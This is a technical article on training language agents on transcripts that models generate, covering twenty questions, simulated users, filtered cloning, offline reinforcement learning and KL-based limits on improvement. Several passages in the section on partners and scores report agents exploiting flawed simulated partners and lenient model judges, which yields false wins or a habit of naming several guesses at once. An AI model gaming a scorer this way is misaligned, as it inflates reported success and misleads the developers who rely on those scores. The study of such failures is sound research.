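# Training agents on transcripts written by language models: how far the generating model limits the learned policy

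## Agents trained on transcripts written by language models

A language agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several turns, for instance by questioning a customer, bargaining over a price or operating software tools. To learn this, an agent needs examples of whole interactions, and developers increasingly have a language model, called the generator, write them. A transcript, or trajectory, is the full record of one game, conversation or task attempt. The generator is often the same model that later learns from the transcripts, or a closely related one.

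An agent that only imitates the model that generated its transcripts is unlikely to outplay that model. But transcripts usually come with scores, and an agent that learns from them can favour the generator's good moves over its bad ones. How far the agent can then surpass the generator depends on the learning method and the standard of comparison, since an agent may beat the generator's average game without coming near its best one.

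### Learning twenty questions from written games

In twenty questions, one player, the answerer, thinks of an object, and the other, the guesser, tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. The game is one of eight test tasks for language agents in *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), where the agent plays the guesser. The researchers generated its training games in two steps, using a list of 158 objects. They first prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to play both sides of 1,000 games. One prompt told the model to ask whatever question would narrow down the possibilities most, and another gave it the object and asked for a yes or a no. They then trained two smaller models on these games, one on the questions and one on the answers, and had the pair play 100,000 more. (The main text names GPT-2 medium as the smaller model, but the appendix names FLAN-T5-XL.)

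The guesser loses one point for every question except the one that names the object and ends the game. A correct guess on the first question therefore scores 0, and a guesser who never finds the object scores −20. The 100,000 games had an average score of −17.3, and the guesser found the object in 31% of them. This guesser played poorly, and people who train a new one on its games hope it will play better.

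### Why a model writes the games, and which model

The usual reason to train agents on transcripts written by language models is cost. An agent that learns by trial and error needs many conversations, and *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) judged that holding them with real people could be prohibitively expensive and slow. By comparison, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten kinds of game, from twenty questions to Battleship, in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, and estimated the fees for outside models at no more than $1,000 for one full run of data generation and testing. They also point to the risk of deploying a partly trained agent to real users, where its errors can do damage.

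Suitable human records may not exist. Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, observe that a firm that wants its agent to follow a particular workflow may have no examples of it. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, argue that the many questions and answers on the web rarely show what the person asking already knew, and a question's usefulness depends on that. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) cites scarce training data as the reason for generating synthetic dialogues for agents that use software tools. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that expert annotation is hard to scale, and that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches human level.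 Records of real customers also contain personal details, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues could release their generated games with no identifiable or sensitive information.

A model can be trained on transcripts it generated itself. Tajwar and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, play twenty games for each secret topic, using a sampling setting that made unlikely words more probable. They then trained the same model on its better games. In a three-round variant, the model trained in each round generated the games for the next.

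In other projects, a stronger model writes the transcripts. Auzina and colleagues began by training two small Qwen3 models, from Alibaba, on games played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) used GLM-4.6 to write 10,000 tool-use transcripts for Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The larger of Auzina and colleagues' two models won 5% of its test games before it imitated Gemini's games and 13% afterwards, but this improvement does not show that it overtook Gemini.

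### Policy, return and four ways of learning

A policy is the rule that chooses the next move given the history so far. It need not be deterministic: a language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible next question. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard definitions, which for twenty questions come to the following. Let the object be $y$, the questions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the answers $o_1,\dots,o_T$, and let $h_t$ stand for everything said before question $t$. The probability that policy $\pi$ produces the transcript $\tau$ is

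$$p_\pi(\tau)=P(y)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid y,h_t,a_t).$$

The return $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of one transcript, and the quality of a policy is its expected return, the average of $R(\tau)$ over the transcripts it would produce. Training changes only the factor $\pi$. The answerer determines the last factor, and whatever assigns the rewards determines $R$.

Behaviour cloning trains the agent to predict the guesser's next question at every point in every transcript. It needs transcripts but no scores. The agent learns foolish questions along with clever ones, in roughly the proportions the generator asked them.

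Filtered cloning applies the same procedure to only the best-scoring transcripts, so it needs a score for each transcript and enough transcripts left to train on after filtering. Abdulhai and colleagues kept the top 10% of their twenty-questions games. Because the filter accepts or rejects whole games, it keeps pointless questions from lucky wins and discards excellent questions from lost games.

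Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed set of scored transcripts, with no new interaction, but it makes use of the bad ones as well. It tries to learn which actions lead to higher return. A common way is to estimate a value $Q(h,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it asks question $a$ after history $h$. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, build on a rule that computes such values backwards from the end of the game. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, it reads

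$$Q(h,a)=r+\max_{a':\;\pi_\beta(a'\mid h')>0}Q(h',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $h'$ the history after the answer, and $\pi_\beta$ the policy that produced the data. The value of a question thus depends on the best known continuation, which may come from a different game. This permits stitching: the agent can join a good opening from a lost game to a good ending from another, and play a game that no single transcript shows. The condition under the maximum confines the agent to questions the generator might have asked, since value estimates for anything else can be far too high.

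In online reinforcement learning, the current policy keeps producing new transcripts, so an answerer and a scorer must run throughout training. Offline methods need only a file of transcripts. After initial training on Gemini's games, Auzina and colleagues had their agent play groups of sixteen games and raised the probability of questions that earned more than the group's average. At this stage the agent generates its own training data, which improve or deteriorate as the agent does. If copies of one model take all the roles, this is called self-play.

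### From human records to model-written ones

Reinforcement learning for dialogue is older than large language models. According to Verma and colleagues, researchers have treated conversation as a sequential decision problem since the 1990s. Early systems reduced a dialogue to abstract states and actions, then used a template to turn the chosen action into words. Some groups used recorded human conversations to estimate how a user would respond, and trained the system against that estimate. In 2011, Georgila and Traum trained negotiating agents that acted as simulated users for each other.

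In the second half of the 2010s, neural networks began to learn directly from text, often by talking to another trained agent. An agent could now exploit flaws in its simulated partner, and its language could become unintelligible.

Verma and colleagues used human dialogues instead of a simulated partner. They trained a seller agent offline on dialogues in which paid crowd workers bargained over 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. A language model proposed five replies at each turn, and a learned value function scored them in combination with possible prices. There were few public records of goal-directed conversation with a measurable outcome, and Verma and colleagues report that this limited their choice of task.

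Games written by language models ended the shortage. A year after *CHAI*, Abdulhai and colleagues published their 100,000 games of twenty questions. Ulmer and colleagues then had a 30-billion-parameter model play the client and a 7-billion-parameter model play the agent, generated about 9,000 dialogues, and trained the agent on those that completed most of a prescribed workflow. Training on all the dialogues, or on a random selection, brought little or no improvement, so most of the gain came from filtering.

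The survey of methods in *WRIT* (2026) shows that full transcripts have since become a common form of supervision for agents that serve users and operate tools. Several of those methods simulate the user. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model plays every role in the conversation and learns online from the resulting transcripts instead of from a fixed set.

### The partner and the score

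Agents have exploited their partners in the past, which suggests a problem with generated dialogue that is harder to see in twenty questions. The generator often writes the partner's lines as well as the agent's, and sometimes writes the whole conversation at once, as in an imagination engine. A model may also assign the score. The generator's errors can therefore affect the agent's actions, the partner's replies and the score.

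Errors in the actions are the easiest of these to correct. A wasted question loses a point, so a method that learns from returns can learn to avoid it.

When the partner makes errors, it changes the environment in which the agent learns. Auzina and colleagues print sample games that contain such errors. In a game about the Indian city of Ujjain, the simulated resident denied that the city was in India, then placed it in central India in the next answer. A simulated customer with a vibrating car said that it was a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again, then a Toyota Camry, while the agent used up its twenty questions on makes and models. Good questions cannot recover the truth from a partner this inconsistent, and an agent that trains on enough such games will adapt to partners that contradict themselves about basic facts.

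Comparisons with real people suggest that the distortion is systematic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and volunteered complete information early. When an agent made a mistake, they changed course without comment, whereas people would push back. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of human likeness, compared with 92.7 when people were compared with other people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully.

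The choice of simulator also matters. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real and simulated users in coding and writing tasks across 24 simulators, though two complementary simulators combined came closer to real users than either did alone. All three studies measured simulated users directly and did not train agents on them. We can only infer that training also suffers, but the inference is a small one, because an agent that meets only patient customers gets no practice with impatient ones.

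Scoring errors change what the agent is trained to do. In Abdulhai and colleagues' version of twenty questions, a program checks that the only nouns in the final guess are the name of the object, which leaves little room for error. Open-ended tasks allow no such check. Tajwar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, both as the partner in a city-guessing game and as the judge of success. In one game the partner gave away the answer, Camagüey, the agent repeated it, and the judge counted the game as a win. A manual check of 200 supposed wins in four tasks found three false ones, or 1.5%, and the larger GPT-4o made such mistakes less often. Even at this low rate, training on wins makes the behavior that produced them more frequent, including the behavior that produced false wins.

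A lenient judge can also shape an agent's style of play. In two of Auzina and colleagues' sample games, the secret word was "honeycrisp", and the judge declared the game finished when the agent had named that apple only in a list with one or two others. An agent trained under this rule has an incentive to name several candidates at once. However, the trained agents' success rates held up when Auzina and colleagues replaced the answerer with stronger models, so the gains do not seem to depend on one particular answerer. Models that grade the quality of a conversation tend to score it too high. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale. An agent may therefore score higher than the model that generated its training transcripts but perform no better, or worse, with people.

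### Three standards of comparison

Even with a truthful partner and a correct score, "better than the generator" can mean three things. The agent may exceed the generator's average return, exceed the return of the generator's best recorded transcripts, or produce behavior outside the generator's support, which is everything the generator produces with non-zero probability.

Suppose a generator has played ten games of twenty questions with the list of 158 objects. In five games it opened with a broad question such as "Is it alive?", and in the other five it started by naming objects.

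| Opening | Returns of the five games | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Broad question | −9, −10, −12, −13, −16 | −12 |
| Named object | −3, −17, −20, −20, −20 | −16 |
| All ten games | | −14 |

An agent can learn from the scores that opening with a broad question works best. If it always opens that way and otherwise plays like the generator, its expected score is about −12. That is better than the generator's average of −14, but well below the best recorded game (−3) and the average of the best three (−7.3).

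Filtered cloning could do worse on the same data. A filter that keeps the top tenth keeps only the game that scored −3, in which the guesser tried dog, horse and cow, and the object happened to be a cat. An agent that copies this opening would score about −16 on average, below the generator's average. With 100,000 games, a filter has many more to choose from, but luck still affects which ones it keeps.

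Luck also makes the best recorded transcript a poor benchmark. If all 158 objects are equally likely, a guesser needs on average at least $\log_2 158\approx 7.3$ questions, including the final one, which carries no penalty. No policy can therefore average better than about −6.3, so even a perfect guesser would average a lower score than the game with the cat. A fair comparison uses the agent's average and the generator's best results over many objects, and states how many attempts the generator had, because the best of a hundred games will usually beat the best of ten.

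The generator's support includes games that are not in the record. A guesser who knew the list and halved it with every question would identify the object within eight answers and score −8 at worst. None of the ten games looks like that, but if the generator has some chance of asking each of the required questions at the right moment, the perfect game is within its support. An agent that learned to play it would then score well above the generator's average without leaving the support.

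A language model's support is enormous because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words. Sampling settings reduce it. At each step, Tajwar and colleagues excluded every token (a word or word fragment) less than 0.3 times as probable as the most likely one. Coverage is more useful to a developer than support. It describes how readily the generator produces good responses, measured by how many samples it takes to get one. Theory sets formal limits on what a fixed set of transcripts can teach, and in practice those limits appear as poor coverage. With twenty attempts per topic, Tajwar and colleagues' model won at least one game of twenty questions for 84% of the topics. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, they obtained a win for only 38.9% of the codes even with a hundred attempts per code, so the remaining codes had no winning transcript to learn from.

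## What theory says a fixed set of transcripts can teach

A perfect clone of one generator chooses each move with the same probabilities as the generator, so it gets the same average return. The outcome is less obvious when the transcripts come from several generators, such as one that is good at opening a game and another that is good at finishing it. A clone trained on all the transcripts might combine their strengths.

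### Perfect imitation and the majority vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that it cannot. In their model, $k$ experts respond to the same situations, and for each situation chance picks the expert whose response goes into the data. Let $f_i(y\mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives response $y$ in situation $x$. A learner with unlimited data, free to choose any function, minimises its prediction loss by matching the experts' average, $\bar f=\frac1k\sum_i f_i$. The expected reward in a situation is $\sum_y f(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, which is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

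$$R(\bar f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

If three experts win 30%, 40% and 80% of the time, the clone wins 50%. The same holds for whole games when one expert plays each game from start to finish and the clone sees the full history. The clone then reproduces the mixture of transcripts, so it gets the mixture's average return.

The proof depends on the expert being chosen at random. If each expert responded only in the situations it handled best, a perfect clone would learn the best response in every situation and outperform them all. Zhang and colleagues leave such cases to later work. Transcripts from language models are usually closer to the random case, since each model plays whole games, including the phases it plays badly.

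The proof also assumes that the clone samples its moves in the proportions it has learned. Language models have a temperature setting that changes those proportions. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely moves, and at zero the model always makes the most likely one. A clone that samples at a low temperature can beat every expert it learned from.

Suppose three generators play in three equally common kinds of position, each with four possible moves, one of which is best. Each generator always plays the best move in a different one of the three kinds and picks at random in the other two, so it plays the best move half of the time. In every position, the clone gives the best move a probability of one half and each of the three wrong moves one sixth, so sampling from these probabilities also produces the best move half of the time. At zero temperature, the clone always picks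 the most probable move, which is the best one in every position.

Low temperature works here as a majority vote. The generators agree on the best move more often than on any particular mistake, so it filters out scattered mistakes but keeps the ones the generators share. If two of the three make the same wrong move in some position and the third makes the best one, an ordinary clone is right there a third of the time, and a clone at zero temperature is never right. Zhang and colleagues state that sampling at a sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always making the most likely move does.

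A single generator that plays well but makes random mistakes also benefits from the vote. In that case training is unnecessary, because lowering the generator's own temperature has the same effect. To measure what training adds, a developer has to compare the generator and the trained model at the same temperature. Zhang and colleagues tested their prediction with models trained on human chess games. They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond its experts' abilities.

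### One round of learning from scores

With scored transcripts, a learner can imitate selectively. For a single decision, let $q(a)$ be the probability that the generator gives reply $a$, and let $\mu(a)\ge 0$ be that reply's mean reward. Reward-weighted cloning weights each training example by the reward it earned. If rewards are only 0 or 1, this is the same as cloning only the successes.

Across a large set of examples, reply $a$ carries a weight of $q(a)\mu(a)$. The weights add up to $J=\sum_a q(a)\mu(a)$, which is also the generator's average reward. A perfect clone of the weighted examples therefore gives the reply with probability

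$$q'(a)=\frac{q(a)\,\mu(a)}{J}.$$

Its average reward follows by substitution:

$$J'=\sum_a q'(a)\mu(a)=\frac{\sum_a q(a)\mu(a)^2}{J}=\frac{J^2+\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{J}=J+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{J}.$$

This is the variance of the replies' mean rewards when the generator chooses the replies. It cannot be negative, so one exact round never lowers the average reward.

| Reply | Generator's probability $q$ | Mean reward $\mu$ | Weight $q\mu$ | Probability after one round |
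|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.424 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.303 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.273 |

The generator's average reward is 0.33 and the variance is about 0.050, so training raises the average by 0.050/0.33, or about 0.15, to about 0.48. The trained policy still gives the worst reply more often than any other, and its average is far below the 0.9 it would get by always giving reply C.

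The update rule predates its use with language models. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) derived it for tasks with many steps, where $\mu$ becomes the expected return after taking an action and then following the old policy. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same rule is the training target when a language model learns from its own scored outputs, as in STaR, RAFT and ReST. The model comes close to that target only if it takes enough training steps on each batch.

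Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the gain from cloning successes equals the variance term for one decision and is at least that large over many turns. The gain can be larger over many turns because a better move now often leads to positions where the policy has also improved. The guarantee assumes that the clone fits the successful transcripts exactly, which no finite set of transcripts allows.

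An agent can learn little from the scores if all the generator's replies are about equally good. In Russo's example, the generator chooses evenly between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. Cloning the successes raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the better action's rate. If the generator always gives the same reply, there is nothing to select, even if that reply is poor. Running the generator at low temperature therefore leaves less variation to learn from, although low temperature can improve the play of a finished agent.

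Reward-weighted cloning makes rare good replies more common only slowly. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, one round can multiply a reply's probability by at most $1/J$, where $J$ is the average reward. With the average of 0.33 in the table, a perfect reply that the generator gives once in 10,000 attempts would appear about once in 3,300 after one round. The cloned policy can thus exceed the generator's average reward, and perhaps the average of its best recorded transcripts. In this exact form, however, the method leaves any reply with zero probability at zero, and Brun and Sun (2026) show in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that this remains true however many rounds follow.

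Adding a constant to every reward also changes the gain. Scores in Twenty Questions range from −20 to 0, so a developer must shift them upwards before using them as weights. Adding 1 to every reward in the table leaves the variance unchanged but raises the divisor from 0.33 to 1.33, so the gain falls from 0.15 to 0.04. Štrupl and colleagues also show that some other transformations can change which policy is best, even when they keep all rewards in the same order.

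Russo's result offers a cheap check on training. The relative gain in one decision equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies,

$$\chi^2(q'\,\|\,q)=\sum_a q(a)\left(\frac{q'(a)}{q(a)}-1\right)^2,$$

which a developer can compute without playing or scoring any new games. In the example above, both numbers are 0.46. If cloning the successes has barely changed the policy, it has barely improved it. Russo notes that nobody yet knows how well this works in large training runs, where the fit is imperfect.

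### How luck misleads a filter

The variance in the formula measures differences between replies. The same reply can also lead to different outcomes by luck, and a filter that uses only outcomes cannot separate these two sources of variation.

Suppose that half of the recorded games contain a gamble that wins 30% of the time, and the other half a steady move that wins 60%. The overall win rate is 45%. One third of the wins come from the gamble and two thirds from the steady move, so a clone of the wins still gambles in a third of its games. It wins

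$$\tfrac13\times 30\%+\tfrac23\times 60\%=50\%.$$

More transcripts do not help, since a larger set contains lucky gambles in the same proportion. A method that estimates action values also counts the losses. It calculates that the gamble wins 30% of the time and the steady move 60%, so it always makes the steady move.

The difference grows when the good move is rare. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct such a case. With the rarity set to 1%, the generator makes an excellent move, which wins 99% of the time, in 1% of its games, and in the rest it makes a move that wins 1% of the time. Each move then accounts for half of the wins. Cloning only the winning games therefore raises the win rate from about 2% to 50%, but always making the excellent move, which was in the data, would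 win 99% of the time.

As in the game with the cat, a filtered clone can also learn to take an action that loses on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game with three equally common actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 in half of its games, but large losses in the other half bring its average to −2.5. An agent that clones the games with a reward of 1 takes the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, although it could have got 1 every time by taking the first.

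Russo studied how strict a filter should be when a generator picks evenly among 100 options. One option reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, with rewards that tend to be near 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds work much better than weighting by reward, because the reliable option nearly always passes and the others often fail. But if the threshold is too high, the filter selects the volatile options for their occasional near-perfect rewards, and the agent's average reward falls below the generator's. The top-10% filter that Abdulhai and colleagues applied to twenty questions carries this risk, though theory alone can't establish whether it was too strict.

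When a model writes a text alone, its word choices fully determine the text, and Russo shows that a perfect clone of the successful texts then reproduces their distribution. This no longer holds in a conversation with a customer or an answerer, because most of the luck comes from the partner. A clone can copy what the agent said in a successful sale, but the next customer may be harder to persuade.

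Estimates of action values can be misleading when the transcripts contain few examples of each action. If 50 different gambles each win 30% of the time and each occur twice in the transcripts, an average of 4.5 of them will have won both times. Their estimated win rate will be 100%, compared with 60% for the steady move, so a method that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of these gambles. Practical offline methods therefore lower their estimates for actions with few examples, or keep the agent close to what the generator usually did.

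Estimating values is the better method in principle, but it requires good estimates, and these precautions do not always produce them. Paster and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning, a widely used method that makes deliberately cautious value estimates. It found the certain payoff in their gambling game, but in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent it scored only 0.61 out of 1, whereas an agent trained to imitate moves that led to a requested return scored 0.80.

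### Stitching two conversations together

Action values can also be used for stitching. For example, suppose an agent that changes flight bookings loses a point for every turn. In one transcript, it takes two turns to verify the customer's identity and six to change the booking. In another, verification takes six turns and the change takes two. Both transcripts last eight turns and score −8, so a filter based on score ranks them equally.

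Suppose the situation just after verification is the same in both transcripts. An offline method that works backwards from the end first compares the two ways of continuing from there. One loses six points and the other loses two, so the value of the verified state is −2. The method then compares the two openings. The quick verification loses two points and leads to that state, for a total of −4. The resulting policy combines the quick opening with the quick ending and finishes in four turns.

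A clone that recognises the shared situation can also produce the four-turn conversation, but only by chance. It picks each opening half the time and, independently, each ending half the time, so a quarter of its conversations take four turns, a quarter take twelve, and the average stays at eight. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that imitating actions according to the return that followed them does not solve the problem in general, even with unlimited data, because the method scores each action by the whole transcript it came from.

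When an agent learns by judging whole transcripts, the number it needs can grow very quickly with their length. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a simple game, with no randomness in its rules, in which a good first move is hard to recognise from total returns. An agent that imitates according to returns needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ transcripts to learn this game, where $H$ is the number of steps, or about ten billion for twenty steps. A method that works backwards needs enough examples of the individual steps, but does not need to see a whole good game.

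All this depends on two transcripts passing through the same state. In a maze the state is a location, and many routes cross it. A language model's state is normally the entire conversation so far, so two conversations share a state only if they have been identical word for word up to that point. The two verified customers above are therefore in different states, because one verification took two turns and the other six. A method that treats every history as separate can compare different continuations of the same opening, but it can't attach the ending of one conversation to a different opening.

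Zhang and colleagues found that most chess states between move 16 and the endgame occur only once in their data. Free conversation can continue in far more ways than a chess game, so exact matches will be rarer still after the first few turns.

Stitching is possible with language because neural networks generalise. A network may assign similar values to two histories because both end with a verified customer and an open booking, even though the words differ. This can go wrong when the details it ignores matter. For example, a customer who spent six turns proving their identity may have less patience for the next question. The theory of stitching covers what an agent could gain by treating two histories as equivalent, but not whether a given network treats the right histories that way.

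### When offline reinforcement learning should beat cloning

Learning action values can correct for luck and permit stitching, but it is harder than imitation, and neither advantage matters in every task. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the guarantees of the two approaches. They assume that a transcript's total return never exceeds 1, as in a task that ends in either success or failure. Their offline method subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated reward, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples of that action grows.

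Four quantities enter the comparison. $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|S|$ the number of possible states, and $H$ the effective length of the task. The fourth, $C^*$, measures how well the data cover the best policy: it is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and takes an action there and how often the data show the same pair. A value of 1 means that the transcripts come from the best policy itself. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from the best possible return is at most

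$$\underbrace{\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H}{N}}_{\text{cloning}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}}_{\text{offline reinforcement learning}}.$$

More data shrinks every term except the first in the cloning expression, which reflects the generator's flaws. With $H=20$ and $C^*=1.02$, that term stays at 0.2 however many transcripts a developer collects. Both expressions are upper limits, so a clone may do better than its limit, but a perfect clone of a flawed generator keeps the flaws.

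If the transcripts come from a flawless expert, Kumar and colleagues find no advantage for offline reinforcement learning. The remaining errors occur in states that the data do not contain, and neither method knows what to do there. The picture changes in several circumstances:

- **Few critical states.** In most situations many actions are good enough, and only a few moments demand the right one, like a narrow doorway on an otherwise open route. Rewards reveal which actions are good enough, so the agent can settle on them quickly, whereas a clone tries to copy the expert's exact choices everywhere.
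- **Different starting situations.** The agent meets beginnings that were rare in the data, so that even expert transcripts cover its task unevenly.
- **Long tasks with noisy data.** The generator makes mistakes but visits the states that matter often enough. The guaranteed shortfall then grows with $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for cloning an expert. If a task becomes four times as long, the first limit doubles and the second quadruples.
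- **Useful parts in poor transcripts.** Failed attempts contain segments that belong in a good solution, and the agent can stitch them together.

Filtered cloning falls between the two approaches. Discarding weak transcripts lowers $C^*$ by bringing the data closer to the best policy, but it leaves fewer examples, and the limit still grows in proportion to $H$.

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions in small grid mazes, simulated robot tasks and Atari games. In one robot task, a clone of expert demonstrations succeeded 14.5% of the time, while offline reinforcement learning succeeded 85.7% of the time with an equal amount of noisier data that included failed attempts. When trained on the expert data instead, offline reinforcement learning succeeded 12.3% of the time before careful tuning and 23.5% after. In a large maze, it never reached the goal when trained on expert data, even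 after tuning, and cloning rarely did.

None of these tests used language. If a state is a whole conversation, $|S|$ is so large that both limits exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. The conditions in the theory still suggest which method to try. Generated games of twenty questions are noisy and fairly long, which favours offline reinforcement learning. Near-perfect transcripts of short tasks would favour cloning. Between these cases, the choice depends largely on whether the model can apply what it learned in one conversation to another.

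### A limit for policies that stay near the generator

Many training methods deliberately keep the new policy close to the old one, partly to preserve the model's other abilities. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a generator $\pi_0$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outputs and the logarithm is natural. It is the average, over what the trained policy produces, of how much likelier each output has become on a logarithmic scale. It equals zero when the two policies agree and becomes infinite if $\pi$ produces anything that $\pi_0$ never would. Swapping the two policies generally gives a different number.

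A small divergence leaves little room for improvement. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in average reward cannot exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits that distance in turn. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, sets out this argument for bounded rewards, and for the range from 0 to 1 it gives

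$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a gain of at most 0.10, whatever the training method. Some cases come close to this limit. Suppose a generator is equally likely to give a right reply worth 1 or a wrong reply worth 0, and training raises the right reply's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The divergence is then 0.0201 and the gain is exactly 0.10.

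For a conversation, the divergence has to cover the whole transcript. Training changes only the agent, so the partner's probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the total is the sum of the expected divergences at each of the agent's turns. Small changes at every turn can therefore add up to a large difference. Twenty turns at 0.02 each total 0.4, which allows a gain of 0.45. Once the total reaches 2, the formula allows a gain of 1 and no longer rules anything out.

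The square-root formula gives only an upper bound on the gain, and the true limit depends on what the generator produces. The reward-weighted clone with the three replies has a divergence of about 0.19 from its generator. The formula would allow a gain of 0.31 at that divergence, but the best possible choice of probabilities gains only about 0.155. The clone gained 0.15, which is close to that maximum.

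Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive that true limit. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward, and renormalises. A weaker penalty concentrates the policy more strongly on high rewards. The resulting gain is exactly

$$\lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right].$$

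Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared methods with this limit in two tasks, writing summaries and giving safe answers. Drawing several outputs from the original model and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short. At least in these tasks, the trained models could have earned more reward at the same divergence from the original model. However, when training follows a flawed reward score, the loss in true reward can grow exponentially with the size of the error and with the weakness of the penalty.

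The same work shows how to estimate the best possible gain before training, using only the generator's outputs and their scores. The estimate converges as the number of outputs grows, but it can miss rare successes. A reply that the generator gives once in 10,000 attempts will be absent from about nine in ten samples of 1,000 outputs, and estimates from those samples will omit its contribution to the gain.

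## What theory says repeated rounds can add

A developer can repeat reward-weighted cloning by letting the trained policy write the next set of transcripts. After $n$ exact rounds, reply $a$ has probability

$$q_n(a)=\frac{q(a)\,\mu(a)^n}{\sum_b q(b)\,\mu(b)^n}.$$

The table continues the example with three replies, whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Rounds | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Average reward |
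|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.424 | 0.303 | 0.273 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.314 | 0.509 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.704 | 0.77 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.90 |

Each round multiplies the probability of reply C relative to B by 1.8 and relative to A by 4.5, so the average reward tends to 0.9. Repetition thus closes the large gap that one round left between the agent and the generator's best reply. Wang and colleagues prove that a single-decision policy converges to the best action if it starts with some probability on every action, even if each round takes only a fixed number of training steps towards its target.

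A fourth reply, D, worth 1.0, would never appear if it started at probability zero. If the generator initially produced D once in a million attempts, D would eventually become the most likely reply, but its probability relative to C's would grow by a factor of only 1.11 per round, so it would take about 110 rounds to become as likely as C.

Language models almost never give any text a probability of exactly zero. The last step of the network uses the softmax function to turn each token's score into a probability. It raises $e$ to the power of the score and divides by the sum of these powers for all tokens. An exponential is never zero, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training can reward only replies that have been sampled, so the practical limit is the number of samples, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. An agent that draws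 10,000 replies per round has about a 1% chance of drawing reply D in the first round.

### How many samples a rare success costs

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define coverage by this cost. For a prompt $x$, let $p_x$ be the probability that the policy gives an optimal response, meaning any response with the highest reward available for that prompt. Seeing one takes $1/p_x$ attempts on average, and coverage is the average of this number over prompts:

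$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{p_x}\right].$$

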